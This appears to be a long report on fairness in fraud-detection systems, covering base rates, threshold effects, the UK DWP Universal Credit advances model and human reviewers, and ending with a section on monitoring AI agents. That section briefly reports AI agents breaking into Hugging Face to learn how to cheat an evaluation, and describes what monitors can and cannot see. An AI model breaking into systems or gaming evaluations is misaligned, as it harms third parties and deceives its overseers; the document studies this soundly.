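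The researchers used two artificial datasets of card payments to compare men with women. They set the threshold to allow five false alarms for every fraud the model caught. At that level, the models caught fraud about equally well for both sexes, and the difference in false positive rates looked negligible. But false positive rates are tiny because nearly all payments are honest. If the rate were 0.1% for one sex and 0.2% for the other, the difference would be only a tenth of a percentage point, but an honest payment by someone in the second group would be twice as likely to be declined. When the researchers divided the difference by the larger rate, the result was substantial.

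Removing sex from the inputs did not help, probably because spending habits acted as a proxy for it. The audit measured only the size of the gap, not whether men or women fared worse. It also cannot show how large the gap is at any real bank, because it used simulated customer habits. Its more useful lesson is that a bank that looked only at the simple difference would have found nothing wrong.

The count of false declines also leaves out how much each one matters. Kamalaruban and colleagues point out that a refused payment for essential goods can have immediate consequences, while a refused luxury purchase is usually just inconvenient. They recommend adding up the effects on each cardholder over time.

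### Fraud rings and the patterns they share

The industry has good reason to look for unusual patterns. Organised fraudsters reuse equipment, addresses and methods, so their applications and payments share features that those of unrelated customers seldom share. A system that didn't check for these links would miss much of the most damaging fraud.

*A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) offers some evidence for this. In a public dataset of card payments, the most important inputs were links between transactions, how quickly payments followed one another, and the device's technical characteristics. The study found no statistically significant sign that the weight of these inputs varied with an area's ethnic make-up.

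That is mildly reassuring, but the test compared how much each input affected the scores, not false positive rates. It also inferred ethnicity from billing postcodes, which can hide real differences. An earlier industry study that used postcodes had found no racial difference in what a credit score meant, but Bakker and colleagues found one when they used people's recorded race.

The argument also supports some patterns much better than others. Imagine that a bank receives 3,030 applications from people with Armenian surnames, and that a fraud ring sent 30 of them from one computer. A rule based on surnames flags all 3,030 and is right about 1% of the time, because the ring's members share this trait with thousands of honest people. A rule that looks for many applications from one computer flags the 30, plus perhaps ten from honest people who applied at a public library, and is right 75%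 of the time. The second rule still puts people without their own computer at a disadvantage, but its evidence comes from how the fraud was carried out.

### How little banks publish

Nobody outside the banks can say how often real fraud systems wrongly flag people of different ethnic groups. None of these fraud studies gives such a figure for a named bank. Jesus and colleagues knew of no earlier large public dataset on account-opening fraud. One well-known dataset of European card payments can't be used to study fairness because its columns have been so thoroughly transformed. *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning* (2023) uses a large retail bank's account-opening records but gives no further details about them, citing client privacy.

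Credit scoring is only slightly more open. US law makes scoring companies disclose the main factors behind their scores, but Albanesi and Vamossy note that the law does not require them to publish how well the scores perform.

Fraudsters would learn very little from a false positive rate for each age group, although banks can argue, as the Danish benefits agency did, that fraudsters would exploit details of their checks. A more serious obstacle to publishing error rates by group is that many banks do not know their customers' ethnicity and would have to guess it from surnames and addresses, the same clues that Citibank's reviewers used.

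Selective labels are also a bigger problem for new accounts than for payments. A customer can often confirm a blocked payment within minutes, while an honest applicant whom a bank refuses usually goes elsewhere.

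## Thresholds, base rates and when a disparity counts as bias

A bank that knew its false positive rate for every group would still have to decide which differences to worry about. The size of a gap between groups depends partly on where the bank sets its threshold, and some of the gap may reflect a real difference in how often the groups break the rules.

### False alarms when violations are rare

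Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are violations. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of innocent cases raises 90 correct flags and 999 false ones, so its precision is about 8%. Someone could truthfully call this detector 99% accurate, since it classifies 98,991 of the cases correctly.

Catching more violations would barely help. Even if the detector found all 100, precision would only rise to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%, and a base rate ten times as high would have about the same effect. Bayes' rule, written in odds, shows why:

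odds after a flag = odds before × (share of violations flagged ÷ share of innocent cases flagged).

Here the odds of guilt are 1 to 999 before a flag, and a flag multiplies them by 90. The flag is strong evidence, but the initial odds are so low that a flagged case is still probably innocent.

A system that requires several suspicious facts before flagging someone can still flag many innocent people if it has enough facts to choose from. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* gives the example of a system that checks 1,000 facts about each person, where each fact has a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 particular facts is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if the system flags anyone who matches at least 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocents, because an innocent person matches five facts on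 average.

This calculation treats the facts as independent. Real traits overlap, which usually makes long lists of matches more common.

A fixed threshold also flags more innocent people as an agency collects more data. In another of the paper's examples, a border agency starts with 100 facts about each traveller, each with a 1% chance of an innocent match, and flags anyone with five or more matches. It flags about 0.4% of innocent travellers at first, but if the number of facts grows by 50% a year, it will flag more than half of innocent travellers after about four years. A real agency would presumably notice and raise the threshold well before then.

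### How a strict threshold widens gaps

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms in every group, but not by the same proportion. In the table, honest people's anomaly scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

| Threshold | Flags per 100,000 honest people, group A | Flags per 100,000 honest people, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
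| 1 | 15,866 | 30,854 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2,275 | 6,681 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 135 | 621 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 23 | 7.3 |

At any score *x*, the height of group B's curve divided by the height of group A's is e^(0.5*x* − 0.125). This ratio grows by a factor of about 1.65 with each extra point, so raising the threshold increases group B's share of the people who score above it.

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 also shrinks the absolute gap, cutting group B's excess from about 4,400 flags per 100,000 people to about 490. An honest member of group B is much less likely to be flagged under the stricter threshold, even though the ratio between the groups is worse. Anyone who compares two systems by their ratios alone could prefer the one that harms more people in both groups.

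In the surveillance paper, Marco Pollanen found the same widening in US census records. He applied an invented screening system to the records of 30,162 real people and assumed they were all innocent. He chose 15 facts as red flags, such as being self-employed, having a high income or being born abroad. Asian-Pacific Islander men had 3.68 flags on average and Black women had 1.49, a 2.5-fold difference.

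| Red flags needed | Asian-Pacific Islander men flagged | Black women flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.6% | 16.9% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 34.3% | 2.2% | 15.5 |
| 6 | 19.5% | 0.6% | 30.3 |
| 7 | 7.7% | 0.07% | 107 |

The last ratio is very fragile because it compares 46 of 601 men with one of 1,399 women. A second woman would have halved it. The 30-fold ratio is somewhat firmer because it compares 117 men with nine women. A different choice of red flags could have put another group at the top, so neither ratio estimates what happens in a real agency.

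*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* concludes that adjusting the threshold cannot remove such disparities and that only equal surveillance can. This is true when the same threshold applies to everyone. Separate thresholds for each group could bring the false positive rates much closer together, although they have drawbacks too.

### When groups really do differ

The best defence of unequal flag rates starts from an agency that knows each person's probability of having broken the rules and can make only a fixed number of checks. It will find the most violations by checking the people with the highest probabilities. If one group has a higher base rate, more of its members will probably be near the top of the list, so the agency will flag that group more often while holding everyone to the same standard.

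Equal flag rates would then mean catching fewer violators and investigating more innocent people. Suppose the least suspicious people the agency flags in the first group each have a 30% chance of being violators, while the most suspicious people it leaves alone in the second group each have a 20% chance. If it flags 100 of the second instead of 100 of the first, it will on average catch 20 violators rather than 30, and it will spare 70 innocent people in the first group but investigate 80 in the second.

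This is a strong argument if the probabilities are right. But agencies mostly estimate them from past enforcement, so selective labels can inflate a group's recorded violation rate. An agency that defends its flag rates with its own case files may be justifying the disparity with data that the disparity produced. Random checks avoid this if the agency does enough of them in each group and reviewers apply the same standard to everyone.

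Innocent people can face extra suspicion because of what others in their group have done. How much of it they should have to put up with depends partly on how much a flag harms them and how much harm the checks prevent, so even a correct base rate isn't enough to decide it.

### The outcome test and its blind spot

Researchers who don't know the base rates often use an outcome test, which compares precision (the share of flags that prove correct) across groups. If an agency needs less evidence to flag members of one group, a larger share of those flags should be wrong. The test is practical because it needs only the results of flagged cases.

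Comparing precision can still give the wrong answer, because precision is an average over everyone flagged, whereas an agency's standard of evidence shows only in the borderline cases. The table describes two invented agencies.

| Agency | Group | Flagged cases and their chance of being violations | Lowest chance that leads to a flag | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 100 at 25%, 100 at 75% | 25% | 50% |
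| First | B | 180 at 25%, 20 at 75% | 25% | 30% |
| Second | A | 100 at 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Second | B | 50 at 25%, 50 at 95% | 25% | 60% |

The first agency applies the same standard to both groups but fails the test, because group B has fewer obvious cases. The second passes despite flagging members of group B on much weaker evidence. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Comparing only the cases just above the threshold would largely solve it, but outsiders would need the scores, and a small group may have too few such cases.

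Equal precision also leaves open how many innocent people each group has among those flagged. The rates are connected as follows:

false positive rate = flag rate × (1 − precision) ÷ (1 − base rate).

When violations are rare, the last term has little effect. If two groups have the same precision but one is flagged at twice the rate, innocent members of that group are about twice as likely to be flagged. A system can therefore pass the outcome test and still distribute false alarms very unequally.

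### The UK model for Universal Credit advances

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people with low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance, which they later repay, to cover the wait for their first payment. In 2020 the National Audit Office found that online applications for advances had been vulnerable to fraud. It put the suspected total at 100,000 fraudulent claims in 18 months, according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

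In 2021, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) introduced a model to score requests for Universal Credit advances before payment. Staff review the high-risk requests and decide whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes a classifier trained on the outcomes of past requests, so its output is a risk score. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, says the model scores almost a million requests a year.

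The department's first known fairness analysis dates from February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities for age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in who was referred and in the outcomes. The department released the analysis only because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, made a freedom-of-information request, and it redacted so much that readers could not tell which age groups or nationalities fared worse.

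Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, the department responded by promising to publish its analysis of bias. It published the analysis in July 2025 as a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025.

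The department calculated two ratios for each group. One compares how often the model referred the group's requests to staff, and the other compares how often those referrals were correct, meaning that staff refused to pay. The department did not produce the last column below, which uses the formula above to estimate how often the model referred honest requests.

| Group (compared with) | Referrals | Correct referrals | Honest requests referred |
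|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | About 1.6 |
| Aged 25–34 (35–44) | 1.13 | 1.22 | About 1.1 |
| Aged 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | About 1.4 |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | About 3 |
| Aged 66 and over (35–44) | 49.24 | 0.23 | 50 to 60 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | About 2.3 |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | About 0.4 |

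The estimate requires a rough figure for the model's precision, which the assessment does not give. DWP reports that high-risk requests prove fraudulent 2.9 times as often as those in a random sample. It also estimates that fraud and error made up between £0 and £60 million of the £0.8 billion paid in advances that year, or at most 7.5%. If about the same share of scored requests is fraudulent, at most 22% of referrals are correct. This ceiling is rough because the £60 million excludes fraud that the department stopped before payment.

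The department says that the comparison sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that staff check the same fraction of each, because the ratio could not be more than 2 if half the sample were high-risk.

### Reading the results on nationality and age

The model passed the outcome test on nationality. The difference between 0.97 and 1 was not statistically significant, so referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as referrals of UK nationals. But honest non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as honest UK nationals to have their requests referred.

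The department instead counted a result as good if both ratios moved in the same direction. This has some logic, because a model with the same error rates in two groups will refer the group with the higher base rate more often, and a larger share of those referrals will be correct. By this standard nationality needed attention, since the higher referral rate did not come with a higher rate of correct referrals. The department said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities for both nationality and age.

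The results for older claimants are harder to defend. The model referred requests from people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those from people aged 35 to 44, and the referrals were correct only 58% as often. Multiplying the two ratios shows that staff still refused requests after a referral about 1.6 times as often for the older group. The higher referral rate may therefore partly reflect more fraud among requests giving those ages, but it came with many false alarms.

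The figure of 49 for people over 65 comes from a group that makes up only 0.1% of the data. They can get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from the older tax credits, so their claims are unusual for reasons unrelated to honesty. The department rightly urges caution about the exact number, but it does show how strict the threshold is. No group can have a referral rate above 100%, so the rate for people aged 35 to 44 must have been about 2% or less.

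When the threshold is this strict, small differences in scores can produce large ratios between groups' referral rates. If the model refers 1 or 2% of UK nationals' requests and each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between the averages would produce the 2.27-fold gap for nationality.

The department judged the result for couples good because both ratios were below 1. By the outcome test, it is one of the worst in the assessment, since referrals of couples were correct only about a quarter as often as referrals of single claimants. Yet the estimates suggest that honest couples were no more likely to be referred than honest single people. Fraud may be much rarer among couples, which lowers precision even when the false positive rate is the same.

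In the 2025 assessment, claimants who reported an illness were referred much less often than those who did not. This weakens one criticism from Public Law Project, which describes the model as having discriminated against people with disabilities, among others. Reported illness is an imperfect measure of disability, but these data do not support a claim that the model singles disabled people out.

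### The department's defence and the missing data

DWP makes a version of the base-rate argument. Fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so fraudulent requests may resemble honest requests from a particular group even if members of that group are no more likely to cheat. This is plausible, and it resembles the suggestion that bank fraudsters prefer to impersonate older people. Honest migrants would still come under suspicion because of what other people write on their forms.

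The department's one good source of evidence on whether base rates differ is its random sample, which includes requests that the model rated as low-risk. Staff are not told which referrals came from the model. But the assessment gives only an overall result from this sample, without a breakdown by age or nationality. The department also has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure fraud in advances, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of the department's correspondence. That helps explain why the official estimate ranges from zero to £60 million.

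Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department tested. Claimants can choose whether to answer questions about characteristics such as ethnicity, and fewer than 70% of those with high-risk requests gave usable answers. The assessment therefore has no results for race, sex or religion, or for combinations of traits. Big Brother Watch treats nationality as a proxy for ethnicity, while the department says nobody can draw conclusions about ethnicity from it. Both are partly right, because a disparity by nationality is a good reason to look for one by ethnicity but cannot show how large the ethnic disparity would be.

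Trendall reports that Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". "Untested" would be fairer, because the department could ask a random sample of claimants for the missing information and follow up those who do not reply. People making fraudulent requests might still lie or refuse.

Whether the model's disparities are acceptable also depends on its benefits. The department told the committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. If no more than 22% of referrals were correct, it also sent staff at least 8,000 honest requests a year. Those claimants usually faced only a short delay, since the median for referred requests that staff approved was one day. That median leaves out any honest claimants whom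 staff wrongly refused, because the department counts every refusal as a correct referral.

### Official responses in 2026

In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens under the Brexit agreements, decided to take no further action over the model. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that officials showed the IMA classified information during discussions and a site visit. This satisfied the IMA that the model does not use "nationality, or similar" as a risk factor, and that the citizens the IMA protects face no increased risk of disadvantage.

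The decision covers only citizens of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, whereas the 2.27-fold ratio is for all non-UK nationals together. The first group may have a normal referral rate and other non-UK nationals a much higher one, but the published figures don't show whether this is so. If the model does not use nationality, the gap must come from other features of the requests, which may be proxies for nationality, signs of fraud or both.

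The department also wrote to Parliament about the model's effectiveness on 10 July, and the Public Accounts Committee released the letter in September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

In October the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of the referrals were upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. Lilian Greenwood, answering for the government, gave none of these figures. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), she replied that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the fairness assessment if a review of an advance request does not count as a fraud investigation, though a claimant whose payment is held up for review may not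 care much about the distinction. The answer also left Parliament without the rates it would need to judge the model.

Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another AI model to help choose Universal Credit claims for review. Officials again said that staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants. These reviews check whether a whole claim is correct, so a false positive could harm an honest claimant considerably more than a day's wait for an advance would.

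## What human reviewers do with a flagged case

DWP calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard" against unfair treatment by its advances model, and agencies in Denmark, France and the United States have given critics similar answers. The protection this gives depends on what reviewers do. They may defer to the score, or follow it more readily when it matches a stereotype. They may also leave flagged people to prove their innocence, even when those people never kept the records they would need.

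### Do reviewers defer to the score?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested for it in the Netherlands by giving people a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other information about the teachers. Some participants read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The first group did not follow the prediction more often than the second, so the researchers found no sign of automation bias. They also found none in a second experiment or in a third one with civil servants.

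This result shows that people did not prefer an algorithm's advice to an expert's, but they could still have given too much weight to both. A reviewer who defers to a flag no more readily than to a colleague may still defer too readily, which leaves the flagged claimant no better off.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm wrong advice does. They gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food-stamp rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each question. The researchers had set the suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% were right.

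On average, suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy from 49% to 70%. But on the 35 questions for which the researchers had prepared wrong suggestions, seeing one roughly halved accuracy. On the four easy questions in this set, caseworkers working alone were right 75% of the time, and those who saw a wrong suggestion were right 30% of the time. The exact size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions, but many caseworkers evidently gave up an answer they would have got right.

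The caseworkers also rejected good advice. With a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often. Their main problem was therefore that they could not tell which suggestions to trust. However, these caseworkers help people apply for benefits rather than investigate fraud, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up, which an investigator can normally do.

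Studies of working agencies show that scores influence staff, but staff don't simply obey them. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of discussions among caseworkers and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. This is worrying for fraud control because the cases that reach a reviewer usually have extreme scores. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave staff at public employment agencies predictions of how long job seekers would be out of work. The predictions were meant to shift effort towards people at risk of long-term unemployment. Staff changed their behaviour, but not in the intended way.

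An agency can stop reviewers from deferring to the score by hiding it from them. DWP gives its reviewers no risk rating, and because control cases are mixed in, they can infer little from a referral alone. Foxglove, a campaign group, describes a similar arrangement in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*. It had spent three years preparing a legal challenge to one of the department's algorithms, and it concedes that it could not prove the algorithm made any decisions about claims.

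The department's published figures also imply that its reviewers clear nearly four in five referrals, or more, so they do not seem to simply approve what the model proposes. This makes the department's answer stronger than most, although nobody has published a check of whether the refusals were right.

### When the score fits a stereotype

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it matches one's existing beliefs about a group. In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

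The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, and if anything they leaned the other way. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Their answers about an imaginary teacher also had no consequences, and they were not under the pressure that a benefits officer faces from a backlog and a manager.

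*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicant had done well at a task. A third of the professionals decided alone, a third had advice from an AI model that used gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a model that did not. The researchers warned those advised by the model that used gender and nationality that relying on its advice might lead them to discriminate.

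The professionals followed both models equally often. Even when the model clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. Those who used the model that ignored gender showed no preference, while those who used the model that favoured men came to favour men themselves. A reviewer who often overrules a biased system can therefore still pass on its bias.

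The experiment gives little support to the idea that advice amplifies people's prejudices. Professionals who said they preferred a certain kind of applicant chose that kind more often, including by overriding the fair model, as the paper's conclusion emphasises. But they acted on their preferences to the same extent with either model as with no AI.

Gosciak and colleagues changed the client's age or sex in a question and found no significant effect on caseworkers' accuracy, though they did not vary ethnicity. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo gave child-protection supervisors in Northampton County, in the United States, a risk score for some of 4,752 referrals, chosen at random. They found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

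Only one of these studies involves fraud investigators. *Listening to snitches* tested how US welfare-fraud units respond to people who report someone else. Poor English made the units less likely to take up a report if the writer seemed to be White, but it did not count against Latina writers in the same way. In interviews, investigators said that errors by White writers added to their doubts about the public's reliability, while reports from Latinas with limited English seemed especially promising. This shows that investigators can interpret the same feature differently depending on the writer's group, but it is not selective adherence, because the groups are those of the informants and not the suspects.

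Studies have found selective adherence, but not consistently, so an agency and its critics both need evidence before concluding whether its reviewers are prone to it.

### Why an unusual case can feel wrong

Reviewers often have to judge whether something looks normal, a word whose meaning is not purely statistical. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2016) asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities. One group estimated the average amount of each, another the ideal amount and a third the normal amount.

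| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Lies told a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Percentage of students who cheat in an exam | 34.6 | 3.5 | 16.0 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.8 | 4.0 | 18.5 |
| Money cheated on taxes | 605 | 136 | 637 |

In 14 of the 20 cases, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal. People thought the average person watched more television than was normal. The last two rows are among the six exceptions. The one on taxes matters here because it concerns cheating. When the researchers repeated the study with more people, three of the six exceptions remained, so something besides the average and the ideal must also affect what people call normal.

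Two further experiments tested for the same mixture of average and ideal without using the word "normal". In one, people rated amounts as large or small. The point at which an amount counted as large depended almost entirely on the average and only slightly on the ideal. The ideal had a much stronger effect in the other experiment, in which 542 people rated examples of categories such as teachers, dogs and grandmothers. A sweet grandmother who knits and tells stories seemed more typical than a somewhat grumpy one, even though people rated the grumpy one as more average.

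The fourth study tested cause and effect with an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar". Participants saw 100 stagnars, each graded for how well it worked, and the researchers varied the average length and the best length separately. Some participants then adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar, and both lengths influenced their answers. Others adjusted it to show an average stagnar, and their answers were not drawn towards the best length, so the first group had not simply misremembered the average.

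A reviewer may know that a habit is common and still not see it as normal. For example, an official might know that many elderly people from Pakistan live with their children, but find the arrangement odd because it differs from the official's idea of how pensioners should live.

But the experiments explain only part of why an unusual case feels wrong. They show that people's ideas of what is good affect what they call normal, whereas suspicion of an unusual case requires the opposite step, from "rare" to "bad". Bear and Knobe did not test that step, though they cite suggestive work in which children concluded that if members of a group always eat orange berries, it is wrong for a member to eat another kind. No participant in these studies was an investigator or had to decide whether someone was cheating. Reviewers also have a simpler reason to be suspicious of a case, since the system sent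 it to them.

### Proving innocence without records

A reviewer who has no prejudice and no faith in the score can still treat honest people unequally by asking all of them for the same proof. In the first invented example with groups A and B, the system flagged 98 innocent people in each group, plus 140 violators in group A and 14 in group B. Suppose reviewers drop a case only if the person can document an innocent explanation. Suppose also that 90% of the innocent people in group A and 40% of those in group B have the documents, and that no violators do.

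| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people flagged | 98 | 98 |
| Innocent people penalised after review | 10 | 59 |
| Violators penalised after review | 140 | 14 |
| Precision before review | 59% | 12.5% |
| Precision after review | 93% | 19% |

Innocent people in group B would be six times as likely as those in group A to be penalised after a flag. The agency might still reasonably conclude that its reviewers were doing good work, because it would see overall precision rise from 44% to 69%.

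The reviewers wrongly give a missing document the same weight in both groups. By Bayes' rule, a missing document multiplies the odds of guilt by 10 in group A, where one innocent person in ten lacks it, but by less than 2 in group B, where six in ten do. Similarly, a missing itemised receipt is strong evidence against a supermarket but weak evidence against a grocery whose till prints only totals.

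Some innocent facts leave no record at all. No document can prove that a Danish pensioner and a friend are not a couple.

A risk score can also determine how much proof a person must provide. According to Big Brother Watch, some UK councils accept copies of documents from benefit claimants with low scores but may demand originals from those with high scores and follow up with phone calls and home visits. Two households in identical circumstances can then have different chances of getting their benefits, even if the official who makes the final decision doesn't consider the score.

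A request for proof may be unreasonable even when the records once existed. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. Many had to find payslips from years earlier to disprove the debts. The government eventually had to repay the money, as Abhas Jha's essay *Algorithmic Austerity* recounts.

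### When review corrects errors

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a system's mistakes comes from a US child-maltreatment hotline, where staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate and a software glitch made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues (2022) found that decisions at the hotline had moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced, so staff were not just ignoring it.

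The hotline staff could compare the score with the caller's account. The caseworkers in Gosciak's study had only their memory of the rules, and wrong suggestions misled them badly. The two settings differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that reviewers need evidence from outside the system, which an investigator who only rereads the data behind a flag does not have. HIIG, a German research institute, gives two examples of such evidence in lending: property that could serve as collateral, and a drop in income caused by parental leave.

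The glitch was also an unusually easy kind of error to catch, because it produced scores that did not fit the family in question. A score that reflects a stereotype may be exactly what an experienced official expects.

Two randomised trials support combining scores with human judgement. Baron and colleagues found that supervisors who saw the score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest risk, and that later reports of maltreatment fell. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) let teams consult a score from 1 to 20 for a random subset of 4,681 reported families, and report gains in both efficiency and equity. But both trials tested whether a score improves decisions that people were already making, whereas fraud agencies rely on people to improve on a selection that a score has already made.

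The evidence on how time affects reviewers is less direct. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on automated advice, while having to answer to others for a decision reduced automation bias. In Gosciak's experiment, caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, so they apparently spent no extra time checking the advice, but this does not show that more time would have helped. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) argues that fraud examiners under pressure rely too much on scores and favour familiar kinds of fraud, but offers no experiment of his own.

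Knowledge of the community has the weakest experimental support, although reviewers often seem to need it, as they did with Skyson's homeless customers. None of these experiments tests whether reviewers who have it make fewer mistakes. General experience may not replace it, since years in the job were only weakly related to accuracy among Gosciak's caseworkers.

An agency could hire reviewers from the community for their knowledge of it, but they may bring preferences of their own. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, German and Italian professionals said they preferred applicants of their own nationality. The agency could instead ask people who know the community to supply evidence, and leave the decision to someone else.

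## How AI agents are monitored and where their baselines come from

A fraud investigator can read a whole benefits file, but an AI agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task, and a company may run thousands of agents. Another program, called the monitor, therefore has to do most of the reviewing. The monitor is often an AI model itself, and people mainly look at what it flags.

Monitors have real misconduct to catch. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), they did this to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. But a monitor also has to recognise honest work, and agents are too new for anyone to have a settled idea of what that looks like.

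### What a monitor can read

An agent leaves up to six kinds of evidence.

- Messages show what the user asked for and what the agent replied.
- Tool calls show each tool the agent used, what it entered and what came back.
- Files show what the agent created, changed or deleted.
- Network traffic shows which outside computers it contacted and how much data it sent.
- Written reasoning is the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.
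- Internal activity consists of the numbers that the model computes while it processes text.

Many monitors use only some of these. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that reads only tool calls, because companies often keep an agent's instructions and reasoning confidential. A gateway between the agent and its tools records the calls, so the monitor needs no access to the agent itself.

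Monitoring only tool calls has the same drawback as relying on the food-stamp payment data, which did not show what customers had bought. Suppose a user asks an agent to file a draft report before the last test has run. The messages include the request, but the tool calls show only that two steps came in the wrong order.

### Four sources of a baseline

A developer can record an agent at work and treat what it usually does as normal. This baseline depends on the tasks the developer, or the first users, happened to give the agent. The baseline lacks requests nobody had made yet, tools the company added later, and sensible solutions to problems that had not come up.

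Some baselines come from people's habits, such as when a company's employees log in, how many files they open and how quickly they work. If an agent uses an employee's account, the company's security software may compare the agent's activity with those habits. Reading 400 files in a minute at three in the morning would suggest theft if a person did it, but it may be an ordinary way for an agent to answer a question. ALERT's flag for rapid food-stamp purchases has a similar weakness, because legitimate purchases can also be rapid at shops that pack orders in advance.

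Written policy usually comes from security and legal staff. It can list what an agent must not do or what it may do, and the choice affects who suffers from the gaps. A list of prohibitions lets through harmful actions that nobody foresaw, while a list of permissions blocks harmless actions that nobody foresaw. Liu and colleagues object that trying to write complete rules takes a lot of work and still leaves gaps, but they mainly worry about missed attacks.

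A judge model is an AI model that reads the record of a run and decides whether something is wrong. Its baseline is its expectation of how an agent would do the task, which comes from its training data and from whoever wrote its instructions. This is the most flexible of the four baselines, because a judge can take account of a good reason for unusual behaviour if the record contains one. But the judge may lack information about a company's customs, or about an exception that a manager approved by telephone. This baseline is also the hardest to inspect, because it is not written down.

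Real monitors combine these sources. In *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, Tarre (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor looks for conduct that seems inconsistent with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. The rules are written policy, but the judge model has to infer the user's intent.

It can be difficult to judge whether an agent's method is sanctioned when the user has said nothing about method. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that effective monitoring can detect an agent that "pursues an unsanctioned strategy". If a company has listed the permitted methods, any other method is unsanctioned. If it has listed only the forbidden ones, any other method is allowed. If it has listed neither, the decision is left to the judge model.

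### TraceAegis, from log entry to alert

TraceAegis builds its baseline from recorded runs. One of its two main test agents is a clinic assistant. Patients describe their symptoms, and the agent recommends departments and fetches a checklist for each visit. TraceAegis learns what is normal in three steps.

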